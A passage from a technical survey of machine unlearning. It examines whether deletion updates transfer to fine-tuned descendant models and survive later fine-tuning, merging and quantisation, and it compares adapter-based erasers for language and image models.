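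Transfer also depends on what the update contains. The mathematics change from checkpoint 5 did not help checkpoint 3. But when Lin and colleagues added the full instruction-tuning change from the finished OLMo 2 to checkpoint 3, accuracy at following instructions rose from 15.7% to 68.3%, close to the official model's 75.6%. Even that change failed on a much earlier checkpoint, where accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 25.0% to 1.4%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. If unlearning updates behave similarly, a descendant could be close enough to the base for one deletion to transfer but not another.

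Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PORTLLM*, tested milder drift, closer to that of an ordinary descendant. They trained low-rank adapters for seven tasks on Mistral-7B, then attached them to a version of the model that they had separately trained further on instructions and worked answers. On six of the tasks, the old adapters' accuracy was within about a point of, or higher than, that of new adapters trained on the updated model. On the seventh, GSM8K, the old adapter scored 41.3% and the new one 35.0%.

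The further training in that experiment also used an adapter. When Khan and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the old adapters still helped on every task, raising accuracy on GSM8K from 20.6% to 41.2%. They did not train new adapters on that model for comparison.

Their explanation is weaker than their results. They call the difference between the old and new adapters negligible because the model's full weights are about 80 to 190 times larger. This difference corresponds to Δr − Δp, the error that copying adds, and it should be compared with the adapter itself. An adapter is a small change, so even an entirely wrong one might look negligible beside several billion weights.

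### Repairing a mismatch

Re-basin methods try to undo the reordering of units. TransFusion, which Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues developed, first matches the attention heads of two transformers, using a property of each head's weights that doesn't depend on the order of its units. It then matches the units within each pair of heads and reorders the task vector accordingly. It needs both models' weights but no data.

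They used it to move skills between two separately trained CLIP models. On street-number photographs, adding the unaltered vector lowered accuracy by 22.0 points, while the reordered one raised it by 3.6. On satellite images, the unaltered vector lowered accuracy by 7.6 points and the reordered one raised it by 5.0. Reordering therefore prevented the damage but transferred little of the skill, since direct fine-tuning would raise accuracy by around 50 points on these tasks.

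*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello et al., 2025) introduces GradFix, which instead discards the parts of the vector that seem harmful. GradFix computes the target model's gradient on a few labelled examples of the task, and keeps an entry of the vector only if it moves its weight in the direction that would reduce the loss on most of those examples. If these directions are right for the task as a whole and α is small enough, adding the masked vector can't raise the task's loss.

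With one labelled image per class, GradFix raised average accuracy on five image tasks from 54.5% to 64.5%, compared with 94.7% for full fine-tuning. Using signs from the fully fine-tuned target instead of estimated ones raised accuracy to 85.7%, so most of the shortfall came from poor sign estimates.

Son and colleagues' method, BiCo, translates the vector between coordinate systems. Each training step changes a layer by the product of two things, the input the layer receives and the gradient at its output. BiCo runs the same few examples through both models and finds one rotation, Rin, that lines up their inputs and another, Rout, that lines up their output gradients. For a layer's task vector τ, the translated version is

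τ′ = Routᵀ τ Rin

Both rotations are necessary. With 100 examples per task, aligning only the inputs gave 61.2% accuracy, slightly worse than leaving the target model unchanged, while aligning both gave 79.7%.

Son and colleagues compared several methods on the same pair of CLIP models, averaging over eight image tasks. THESEUS, an earlier method, matches activations without using gradients. The last column gives each method's gain as a share of the gain from full fine-tuning.

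| Method | Labelled images per class | Accuracy (%) | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model alone | 0 | 62.2 | 0% |
| Vector added unaltered | 0 | 54.2 | −26% |
| TransFusion | 0 | 63.7 | 5% |
| THESEUS | 5 | 68.9 | 22% |
| GradFix | 5 | 70.8 | 28% |
| BiCo | 5 | 80.0 | 58% |
| Full fine-tuning | all | 92.9 | 100% |

It isn't clear how much of such a recovery comes from the old vector, because the target model also learns from the examples. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (Kawamoto, Endo and Kera, 2025) trained a rotation for each layer on 100 labelled images per dataset. Average accuracy rose from 51.8% to 71.9%, but training the target model directly on the same images reached 72.9%. GradFix, however, beat direct training in most of its tests. On text, it scored 58.5%, compared with 42.3% for direct training on the same examples.

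### From adding skills to removing data

These results are less encouraging for deletion than for skill transfer. Recovering 58% of a skill produces a useful model, but if an unlearning update closed only 58% of the gap between the hospital's model and its reference, much of the records' influence would remain.

A mismatched update can also damage a model so badly that it seems to have forgotten, as gradient ascent did on MUSE. A test of forgetting on a distant descendant therefore also has to measure abilities that should survive. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues measured these for added skills. On a separate set of images, the unaltered satellite vector lowered the score by 16.2 points, while the reordered one lowered it by less than 0.1.

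The better repairs also need examples of the task. Using GradFix for forgetting would require computing the hospital model's gradients on the forget set and keeping the entries of u that raise its loss, so either the hospital receives the woman's records or the developer receives the hospital's weights. BiCo uses task gradients too. Invented medical records or public text might work in place of the real records, but Son and colleagues did not test substitutes or forgetting. TransFusion needs no task examples, but it recovers the least.

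An ordinary fine-tune probably doesn't need these repairs, since it still uses the base's coordinates. They matter more for a descendant trained from new starting weights, but the evidence for accurate deletion is weakest in that case.

### The missing curve

None of these papers measures how forgetting changes as a descendant drifts from the base, and there may be no published measurement of it. Rezaei and colleagues came closest, taking forget vectors from checkpoints of different ages, but they subtracted them all from the same final model. A holder needs an experiment that applies one update to many descendants at increasing distances from the base.

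Measuring how the effect weakens would take fairly little compute on a small model. An experimenter could train one base on all the invented TOFU authors and another on all except the 20 to be forgotten, then compute the unlearning update u on the first. They would fine-tune both bases on the same unrelated data in the same order, saving copies after 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 steps. Each copy from the second run is the reference descendant for the matching copy from the first, so two fine-tuning runs would give five points on the curve.

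At each point, the experimenter would add u and calculate

share of the gap closed = 1 − D(updated, reference) / D(not updated, reference)

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' predictions on the forgotten authors. The denominator matters because fine-tuning causes some forgetting by itself, as it did when Rezaei and colleagues trained their model on web text. Without it, the experimenter might credit the update with forgetting that drift had caused. The same calculation on the holder's data would show whether u had damaged the new skill.

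The experimenter could repeat the runs with biographies of real authors, and then with computer code, to test whether drift does more harm when the holder's data resembles the forget set. Plotting the results against weight distance, the loss along the line and uᵀHΔp would show which of the three best predicts failure. If uᵀHΔp does, the hospital could estimate whether the update would work before applying it.

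## Does the forgetting last when the holder keeps changing the model?

Holders usually keep changing a model after adding the update. The hospital trains on new letters each year, the hobbyist merges in another model, and people store the weights at lower precision to run the model on a laptop. Each of these changes can bring back some of what the update removed, even if nobody intends it.

Some of that return may be legitimate, because the reference descendant would also change if the hospital trained it further. The forgetting lasts if the updated model stays close to a reference that has gone through the same changes. None of the experiments described here includes such a reference or starts from a transferred update. The researchers applied unlearning directly to a model and then changed it, so their results are only indirect evidence about descendants.

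### Why harmless training can undo an update

Suppose that further training on the hospital's letters would no longer improve its model, so the gradient of its loss is zero. Adding u moves the weights away from that point, and the gradient becomes roughly Hu, where H is the curvature of the hospital's loss. The next training step is then −ηHu, and its overlap with the update is

uᵀ(−ηHu) = −η uᵀHu

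This is negative whenever the loss curves upwards along u. Training on the letters therefore pushes the weights against the update, even without access to the forget set. The push is stronger the more the update hurt performance on the letters.

The same thing happens after a perfect deletion. In the earlier two-weight model, the reference's own fine-tuning restored part of the weight that the exact update had removed. The danger is that an update may have left traces of the records in the weights and only blocked the model from using them, in which case a small reversal could remove the block. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* identifies syntax as the hidden cause of such failures, so the hospital would be at greater risk if its letters are phrased like the woman's records.

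### Training the update to survive

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, add a penalty to ordinary unlearning. Their method, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), trains the model to minimise

ℓu(θ) + λ‖∇w ℓ(w∘θ; D)‖², evaluated at w = 1

The first term is the usual unlearning loss, taken from NPO or RMU. D is a fine-tuning dataset unrelated to the forget set, ℓ is the loss on it, and w is a dummy number that rescales the model's output. The penalty is zero when a slight change in w does not change the loss on D. It comes from invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding a model that is optimal in several training environments at once. Here the environment is the fine-tuning task.

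The penalty guarantees very little by itself, because it covers only one direction of change while fine-tuning can move billions of weights. It also needs tuning, because the model forgot less when λ was too large and the penalty gave no protection when λ was too small.

Wang and colleagues used the mathematics problems in GSM8K as D and made Zephyr-7B-β unlearn dangerous biology. They then fine-tuned the result separately on six tasks:

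- solving the same kind of mathematics problems (GSM8K)
- sorting news articles by topic (AGNews)
- judging whether film reviews are positive (SST-2)
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI)
- working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande)
- spotting questions that mean the same thing (QQP)

In the table, the figures after fine-tuning are averages over the six tasks, and those for dangerous questions are also averaged over three points during training. Guessing would score 25% on the dangerous questions.

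| Model | Dangerous questions before fine-tuning (%) | Dangerous questions after fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy on the new tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 63 | 82.5 |
| RMU | 32 | 58 | 82.4 |
| RMU with ILU | 32 | 35 | 82.3 |
| NPO | 48 | 53 | 80.3 |
| NPO with ILU | 44 | 44 | 81.2 |

Fine-tuning reversed about four fifths of RMU's forgetting, and ILU prevented most of that reversal while barely reducing performance on the new tasks. Fine-tuning reversed less of NPO's forgetting, but NPO had removed less to begin with. Using three datasets in ILU's penalty worked no better than using one. Using the forget set for the penalty worked less well, probably because the penalty then conflicts with the unlearning.

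On an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, fine-tuning after unlearning raised accuracy on the dangerous questions from 27% to 39% with NPO, but only to 30% with ILU. Another method, TAR, which simulates later fine-tuning during unlearning, also ended at 30%, but took about 124 hours to train, compared with two for ILU.

ILU protects less well against training on the forgotten material itself. Briefly training on a small part of the forget set reversed all of RMU's forgetting. With ILU, accuracy on the dangerous questions rose from 32% to 46%.

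The results on MUSE suggest that ILU makes suppression last longer rather than deleting what the model learned. After NPO, the model scored 2.5 out of 100 for continuing forgotten news articles, but fine-tuning on the pronoun task raised the score to 57.3, almost the original 58.4. With ILU it never exceeded 2.1. The retrained model scores 20.8, so ILU suppresses these continuations more than retraining does. It suppresses answers to questions about the same articles less, scoring between 44 and 50 after fine-tuning, compared with the retrained model's 33.1. The text the models produce also suggests suppression. When Wang and colleagues gave an ILU model the opening of a passage about mRNA vaccines, it produced strings of meaningless fragments, even after fine-tuning.

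### The angles between updates

Wang and colleagues explain ILU's durability by comparing directions in weight space. The table gives the cosines between the unlearning update, the weight change from fine-tuning the original model, and the weight change from fine-tuning the unlearned model.

| Pair of changes | NPO | NPO with ILU |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning update and fine-tuning of the original | −0.92 | −0.64 |
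| Unlearning update and fine-tuning of the unlearned model | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning of the original and of the unlearned model | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The middle row matters most. Later fine-tuning partly reverses an NPO update, but it hardly reverses an ILU update because it moves the weights at an angle of about 85 degrees to that update.

This fits the accuracy results, but a negative cosine doesn't prove that the unlearning was bad. In the two-weight model, even the exact update has a cosine of −0.6 with the reference's fine-tuning step, which is more negative than NPO's −0.41. The −0.92 is also surprisingly strong for an update and a fine-tune that are supposed to be unrelated, especially as the same paper treats the mathematics problems and the forget set as nearly unrelated directions.

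### Erased concepts in image generators

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, found a similar weakness in Stable Diffusion, an open model that generates images from text. They erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style with six existing methods and one of their own, SHACE. They then fine-tuned each erased model on four photographs of a dog, using three common techniques: DreamBooth, low-rank adapters and Custom Diffusion.

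The table shows how often ordinary prompts for the erased concept still produced it, before and after 200 steps of DreamBooth.

| Erasure method | Gun (%) | Nudity (%) | Van Gogh (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 → 24 | 44 → 50 | 2 → 8 |
| UCE | 8 → 10 | 28 → 54 | 2 → 2 |
| FMN | 26 → 30 | 52 → 83 | 32 → 40 |
| SPM | 22 → 24 | 44 → 58 | 42 → 50 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 → 14 | 2 → 30 | 2 → 8 |
| ResAlign | 4 → 8 | 12 → 14 | 8 → 10 |
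| SHACE | 0 → 6 | 2 → 6 | 0 → 4 |

Recovery was uneven, and a few scores fell. With Custom Diffusion, for example, ESD's nudity score dropped from 44% to 34%. The gun scores are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts, so a two-point change may be a single image. Recovery was larger with prompts designed to get around the erasure. For Co-Erasing, these prompts produced nudity 12% of the time before DreamBooth and 77% after. For SHACE, the figure rose from 14% to 26%.

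Li and colleagues also tested SHACE and ResAlign with BOFT and LoHa, two fine-tuning techniques they had not used in designing SHACE. With ordinary prompts, guns came back in 4% of SHACE's images under each technique, and in 14% of ResAlign's under BOFT and 12% under LoHa.

Their explanation concerns attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the prompt and image. Fine-tuning barely changes the output of some heads. When an erased model was fine-tuned, the output of these stable heads was also the closest to the original model's. SHACE therefore freezes the 30 most stable heads during erasure, so that erasure has to change other weights instead.

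A control experiment supports only part of this account. With no heads frozen, ordinary prompts produced images of guns 34% of the time after DreamBooth. Freezing 30 heads cut this to 4% when the heads were random or the least stable, and to 6% when they were the most stable. Choosing stable heads did help against the specially designed prompts, but most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning. Much of the durability may therefore come from freezing some heads, regardless of which ones.

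### Merging with a copy that never received the update

If the hobbyist averages an updated model with one that lacks the update, the result contains half the update, u/2, which can produce much less than half the forgetting. In the earlier example with a forget-set loss of 2x², the full update raised the loss by 0.5, but half the update would raise it by only 0.125.

According to *Model Merging*, averaging a fine-tuned model with its base is a common way to restore general skills, such as following instructions, that fine-tuning has damaged. A hospital that did this with the original base would weaken the deletion, probably without noticing, since the merged model might work better. Merging with the updated base would avoid the problem.

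Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, studied what models retain when their weights are averaged. They trained small image classifiers on photographs with a patch in one corner that revealed the class. One model learned to use a coloured patch and another a noise pattern, each with over 98.5% accuracy. As they mixed the two models' weights, the ability to use either patch faded quickly. When both models had learned the same patch, the merged model could still use it.

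This test suggests why deletion and suppression might behave differently, although it did not test unlearning. If the update truly deleted the woman's records, only the copy without the update has a trace of them, so averaging the two copies should weaken that trace. If the update only suppressed the records, both copies have the trace but only the updated copy has the block, so averaging should weaken the block instead.

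Some evidence suggests that forgetting can survive merging. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) describes merging a model that had forgotten ships with one that had forgotten aeroplanes. The merged model failed on both classes, although the second model had presumably still recognised ships. A merge of three models forgot all three classes but did worse on most others. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses TIES-merging to combine separately unlearned image generators, on the grounds that models so close to a shared starting point probably lie in the same low-loss region. That would help the merged model keep its general abilities, but it doesn't guarantee that every unlearning update stays strong enough.

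### How rounding can erase a small change

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, often four instead of sixteen. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the basic formula:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

N is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a block is 0.8 and N is 4, the step Δ is 0.1. In the earlier example, the update of −0.06 lowers the hospital's weight from 0.53 to 0.47. Both values round to 0.5, so rounding erases the update. In the base model, the same update lowers the weight from 0.50 to 0.44, which rounds to 0.4, so the stored change is −0.1, larger than the developer intended.

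Real unlearning updates are far smaller than the gap between neighboring values in four-bit quantization. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) unlearned news articles from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with gradient ascent and ordinary training on retained text. The weights changed by 0.00003 on average, while the gap was about 0.27. After rounding, 99.94% of the weights matched those of the original model.

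If weights are spread evenly between the steps, a change of a thousandth of a step pushes about one weight in a thousand over a rounding boundary, and that weight moves by a whole step. The average change stays about the same, but it is concentrated in a few arbitrary weights. This may be one reason the measured damage varies so much.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, tested several methods, including SimNPO (a simplified form of NPO), on dangerous questions. The table shows some of their results beside the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues' figures are averages over methods that also protect performance on the retain set.

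| Test | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After four-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: share of knowledge kept (%) | 100 | 21 | 83 |
| Mishra and Mehreen: continues forgotten news (out of 100) | 42.2 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| Sadhu and colleagues: biology, Llama, gradient ascent (%) | 76.3 | 26.0 | 31.0 |
| Sadhu and colleagues: biology, Llama, NPO (%) | 76.3 | 44.3 | 42.3 |
| Sadhu and colleagues: cyber, Qwen, SimNPO (%) | 53.7 | 27.0 | 40.3 |

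Rounding can undo unlearning, but it doesn't always. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding raised the score for continuing forgotten news from 1.1 to 5.8 but had almost no effect on the equivalent score for books.

The result also depends on which weights the holder rounds. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, kept the unlearning in a low-rank adapter. After unlearning by gradient ascent, simulated four-bit rounding of the adapter raised accuracy on the forgotten TOFU authors from 2.8% to 26.2%. They saw no such recovery when they merged the adapter into the model and quantised the whole model. Simulated eight-bit rounding reduced accuracy to zero even for models that had forgotten almost nothing. This suggests that the simulation broke the models, though the paper calls eight-bit rounding harmless.

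Most attempts to make the forgetting last with a larger update have worked poorly. Mishra and Mehreen added a penalty to keep the unlearned model's outputs far from the original's. After rounding, the model's scores for continuing forgotten news ranged from 24.2 to 37.0, no real improvement on 24.4. Khan and Sohel included rounding in the training, and the forgetting survived, but accuracy on retained authors fell from about 52% to under 5%.

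Sadhu and colleagues had more success with MANSU, a method that changes only the layers that seem most responsible for the answers to be forgotten, then enlarges each small change to a minimum size. Accuracy on dangerous biology questions was 43.0% before rounding and 39.0% after. The general knowledge score was only three points below the original model's.

Setting a minimum size for each weight change could also work for descendants. If the rounding steps are evenly spaced, a change of at least one full step always alters the rounded value, wherever the hospital's fine-tuning has left the weight. MANSU's minimum is weaker because it uses the smallest gap on an uneven grid, so weights in wider gaps may still round to the same value as before. Nobody has tested whether such a large update would damage the skill the hospital trained into its model.

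### Whether the order matters

Quantisation is the clearest example of a change that can erase the update. Rounded weights each sit exactly on a step, so adding an update smaller than half a step and rounding again returns every weight to its previous value. The holder should therefore add u to the full-precision model before quantising it. Someone who kept only the four-bit file can't apply a typical update by adding it and rounding again.

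If the hospital adds u after fine-tuning, no later training will weaken the forgetting, but none will repair the model's skill at the hospital's task either. Fine-tuning after adding u can repair that skill, but it can also weaken the forgetting. If the hospital responds by adding u again after every round of training, it may end up with nearly two full updates where the developer intended one.

A shared training history seems to help when merging models. Hess and colleagues found that averaging two successive states of one model preserved more than averaging two separately trained models, and they saw the same general pattern when they reversed the order of the two tasks. There may be no published test that applies one unlearning update before and after the same fine-tuning and compares both results with a reference.

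### Would a durable update also transfer better?

The forgetting might last, but this is a conjecture. Fine-tuning an unlearned base gives θ0 + u + Δu, where Δu is the change from that fine-tuning. Adding the update to an existing descendant gives θ0 + u + Δp. The two differ only in where the fine-tuning started, so an update that survives many versions of Δu has a fair chance of surviving Δp as well. The angles also support this conjecture. If the cosines of −0.92 and −0.64 held for the hospital, an ILU update would undo less of the hospital's own training than an NPO update of the same length.

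ILU's penalty is meant to make one part of the gradient small at θ0 + u, which is a different goal from transfer. For the update to transfer exactly over a single training step, the hospital's loss must have the same gradient at θ0 + u as at θ0. The two goals conflict if the base still has a lot to learn from the letters. A developer who wanted transfer could penalise the difference between the gradients at θ0 and θ0 + u, using several public datasets in place of the holders' data.

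A first test would take little work, because Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the original Zephyr on all six tasks. Somebody could add the RMU update and its ILU version to each of those six models, then measure each model's dangerous knowledge and its skill at the new task.

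## Can forgetting be shipped as a small adapter that fits many descendants?

An unlearning update contains one number for every weight in the base model. For a model with eight billion weights at two bytes each, the developer would have to send a 16 GB file to everyone who holds a descendant, for each deletion. People who fine-tune models avoid this problem by sharing low-rank adapters, which are often hundreds of times smaller. A developer can put an unlearning update in the same format.

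### How an adapter works

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. A low-rank adapter leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W.

The small size limits what an adapter can do, because A condenses the input into eight numbers and B computes the correction to the layer's output from those eight numbers alone. For a rank-one example, let A be the row (1, 0) and B the column (0, −2). With the input (3, 5), A gives 3 and the correction is (0, −6). With the input (0, 5), A gives zero and the output doesn't change. In a good unlearning adapter, A would likewise give large numbers for inputs related to the forget set and numbers near zero for everything else.

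To train an adapter, the developer freezes the base and sets B to zero, so that the model starts out unchanged. The developer then runs an unlearning method such as NPO, updating only A and B. *LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a method for language models, trains between 0.1% and 1% as many numbers as the full model contains. For the eight-billion-weight model, that would be a file of 16 to 160 MB. Each step still takes about as much computation as training all the weights, because the gradients have to pass back through the frozen layers, but it needs much less memory.

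The hospital can attach the adapter by keeping A and B in a separate file and computing the correction whenever the model runs, or fold it in by calculating BA once and adding it to the model's weights. Both give the same outputs, so an adapter is an ordinary unlearning update with u = BA. Despite its small size, it can damage the hospital model's skill like any other update.

If the hospital kept its own fine-tuning as an adapter, BhAh, the two simply add up:

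W + BhAh + αBA

The hospital can fold in either adapter, both or neither. It can also combine two rank-8 adapters into one of rank 16 by placing the B matrices side by side and stacking the A matrices. Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately would be a mistake because their product would contain terms such as BhA, which belong to neither adapter.

Attaching the adapter also helps a holder who has only a four-bit copy of the model, because the correction stays separate from the rounded weights. Rounding the adapter as well brought back some of the forgotten TOFU authors in Khan and Sohel's test, so the holder should leave it unrounded.

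### SPM, an eraser for image generators

Stable Diffusion has many descendants that other people fine-tuned and published, so researchers can run tests on image generators that are still missing for language models. In *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023) designed an adapter that is trained once and should then suppress, though not delete, a concept such as Snoopy or Van Gogh's style in all of these descendants.

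Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the image, guided by a numerical encoding of the user's prompt. The adapter, which Lyu and colleagues call a semi-permeable membrane (SPM), changes that network's layers:

y = Wx + γ(aᵀx)b

This adapter has rank one, the smallest possible. The list of numbers a determines how strongly an input triggers the correction, b is the correction, and γ sets its overall strength. An SPM adds about 0.05% to the size of the model. When Lyu and colleagues erased Mickey Mouse, adapters of rank 2, 4 and 8 did no better.

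Training moves the network's prediction for "Snoopy" towards this target:

prediction for an empty prompt − η × (prediction for "Snoopy" − prediction for an empty prompt)

Both predictions in the formula come from the original model. If they were single numbers, 2 for the empty prompt and 5 for Snoopy, the target would be −1 when η is 1. When η is 0, the model would treat "Snoopy" like an empty prompt. A larger η pushes the image further from Snoopy.

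This training also changes images of other things. Latent anchoring limits the damage by sampling other points in the space of prompt encodings and penalising any change in the predictions for them. The chance of choosing an encoding c is proportional to

(1 − |cos(c, target)|)^k

where k is a setting that Lyu and colleagues leave at 1. Encodings unrelated to Snoopy are therefore the most likely choices, while near-synonyms of the target can change along with it. The method needs no training images and no list of concepts to protect.

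Facilitated transport, the other safeguard, acts during generation. It scores the prompt against the erased concept in two ways, by the cosine between their encodings and by the share of the concept's words that appear in the prompt, and sets γ to the higher score. A prompt for a swirling night sky in the style of Van Gogh has a cosine of only 0.46 with "Van Gogh", but it contains the whole name, so γ is 1. For an unrelated prompt, γ is low and the adapter does little.

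The table shows what each safeguard contributed when Lyu and colleagues erased Mickey Mouse from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The match score measures how closely images fit the name "Mickey". The other columns give the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between images from before and after the edit. A higher FID means the two sets are less alike.

| Training and use | Match with Mickey | Change in Snoopy | Change in legislators |
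|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | – | – |
| Erasing loss alone | 45.7 | 103.5 | 60.6 |
| With latent anchoring | 53.7 | 50.3 | 27.3 |
| With facilitated transport | 54.1 | 42.3 | 28.3 |
| With both | 63.0 | 31.3 | 10.7 |

Both safeguards protect other images, but the match with Mickey also rises much of the way back to its original level. Lyu and colleagues argue from sample images that Mickey is already gone and that the lower scores mostly come from changes to the background. They may be right, but a score of 63.0 is weak evidence.

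They also erased individual paintings, which is closer to deleting particular training data. After they erased Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, a copy-detection score comparing images from before and after the edit (higher means more similar) was 0.04. For *Red Fuji*, another Hokusai print, it was 0.77. They had no model trained without the painting to compare against.

### Moving SPM to community models

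Lyu and colleagues trained their adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attached them, without further training, to version 1.5 and to three of the most downloaded community models: Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper-8. This is direct evidence that an update can work on descendants that other people fine-tuned for their own purposes. But the evidence consists only of sample images, so it doesn't show how often the erasure fails or how much it changes other images. (They also erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, but these were tests of the method on other base models rather than of transfer.)

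The samples show some limits. An adapter for "cat" made cats vanish from some pictures and turned other cats into people, often with cat ears. An adapter for nudity failed on community models at a strength of 1 and worked only when Lyu and colleagues doubled the strength. Transfer may not fully explain this, because they also list a strength of 2 among their usual settings for nudity. But a descendant whose layers receive slightly different inputs could easily produce a smaller aᵀx, which would make the correction too weak.

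Training an SPM takes about 1.2 hours on one graphics processor, regardless of how many descendants use it. For 20 concepts and five models, Lyu and colleagues put the total at 24.5 hours, including the time to generate 60 images per model. ESD, which fine-tunes each model separately, would take 70.25 hours. The time saved grows with the number of descendants, but only if the adapter works on all of them. Lyu and colleagues could have measured whether it does by repeating on the community models the tests they ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which used 800 images per concept.

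### Sending a calculation to the holder

*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates an edit directly instead of training an adapter. It changes some of the matrices through which the prompt influences the image. An edited matrix should give roughly the same output for the encoding of the concept to erase, such as Snoopy, as the original matrix gives for the encoding of a replacement, such as "dog". Its outputs for a list of retained concepts should stay the same.

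The method protects the retained concepts by restricting the edit to their null space, the directions at right angles to all their encodings. For example, if a retained concept has the encoding (1, 0) and the target has (1, 1), an edit that responds only to the second number will change the target's output but not the retained concept's. A long list of varied concepts leaves very few such directions, so Li and colleagues protect only the concepts that the erasure would otherwise change most, along with slight variations on them.

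They don't present the result as an adapter, but for a single concept their formula simplifies to one of rank one:

edit = W(c* − c)qᵀ

Here q is a list of numbers calculated from the encodings. The edit contains W, so a descendant's holder could substitute its own matrix for W, and the correction would adjust to the descendant's weights, unlike a fixed BA. The developer would only need to send c* − c and q if the descendant still uses the base's text encoder. The base's q might suit a descendant slightly less well, because the method also uses W to choose which concepts to protect.

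Li and colleagues tested their method on DreamShaper and RealisticVision by erasing Snoopy and Van Gogh's style together. Their evidence is again sample images, which no longer show the erased concepts but still show the rest of the prompt. They don't say whether they reused one edit or calculated a new one for each model, so this may not be a test of transfer.

Repeating the calculation would be easy anyway. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SPEED erased 100 celebrities in five seconds, compared with 29 minutes for MACE, a method that uses training. The share of the erased celebrities' images in which a recognition program identified them fell from 90.2% to 5.9%, while the share for other celebrities fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. Holders may therefore not need a finished update for concepts that have names. The woman's records have no comparable encoding to put in the formula, and her name alone would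 not represent everything the model learned from them.

### Replacing the text encoder

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) edits the text encoder, which converts prompts into numbers, and leaves the image-making network untouched. The holder of a fine-tuned model then replaces its encoder with the edited one. This works for any generator that uses the same encoder, however much fine-tuning has changed the rest of the model.

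Their method, HiRM, trains only the encoder's first block, where earlier research had located visual attributes such as style. But it measures success at the final block, where the words of a prompt have combined into a complete meaning. For a prompt that contains the target, training minimises

average over the words of ‖h − s·r‖²

where h is the final block's output for a word (or piece of one), r is a random direction and s sets the length of the vector. Lee and colleagues first tried to misdirect the first block's own output, but this badly damaged unrelated images. Another version replaces the random direction with the encoding of a broader category, such as "painting" for Van Gogh.

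They moved an encoder that no longer supported nudity to Flux, a newer generator with a different design. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced nudity with the random-direction version. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion are sets of prompts designed to get around erasure, and I2P contains ordinary prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images.

| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4: before | Stable Diffusion 1.4: after | Flux: before | Flux: after |
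|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, short | 95.8 | 0.0 | 88.4 | 37.9 |
| Ring-A-Bell, medium | 95.8 | 2.1 | 87.4 | 39.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell, long | 89.5 | 0.0 | 87.4 | 44.2 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 67.9 | 8.0 | 25.4 | 9.7 |
| I2P | 17.8 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

The edited encoder removed nearly all the nudity in Stable Diffusion but only about half of it in Flux under the Ring-A-Bell prompts. Much of the difference is probably because Flux also uses a second text encoder, T5, which HiRM doesn't change. Flux's images generally matched their prompts as well as before. On the short Ring-A-Bell prompts, the edited encoder still did better than two of the four methods that Lee and colleagues applied directly to Flux. Combining it with one of those two, ESD, cut the nudity rate on those prompts from 41.1% to 12.6%.

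These are the only quantitative transfer results for the three image erasers, and Flux is not a descendant of Stable Diffusion. Lee and colleagues also tested a true descendant, a Stable Diffusion model with its own adapter for making pictures more attractive. The edited encoder removed dogs and frogs while leaving cats, lakes and rabbits recognisable, but the evidence is again sample images.

### Adapters for language models

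*Unlearn What You Want to Forget* (Chen and Yang, 2023) proposed an early version called EUL. It inserts small unlearning layers into T5, a text model, and trains only those layers, which amount to 0.5% of the model's parameters. The training keeps the model's predictions close to the original's on retained data and pushes them away from the original's on the forget set. It also reinforces the model's performance on its task using the retained data, and makes the model worse at filling in missing words in the forgotten text.

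The EUL paper fine-tuned T5 to judge film reviews, then used EUL to make it forget 0.5% of the training reviews, chosen by the names in them. Accuracy on those reviews fell from 100% to 65.7%, while accuracy on new reviews stayed at about 93%. Retraining without those reviews took more than five times as long, but the retrained model still judged 92.5% of them correctly, because judging a review doesn't require having seen it before. EUL therefore forgot too much. It came closer to retraining when the task was to summarise conversations, where the overlap with the correct summaries of forgotten conversations fell from 70.2 to 38.4, compared with 42.4 after retraining.

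EUL also has a way to fuse the layers from several deletion requests into one. The fused layer should give nearly the same output on each forget set as the layer trained for it:

Wm = (Σ XiᵀXi)⁻¹ Σ XiᵀXiWi

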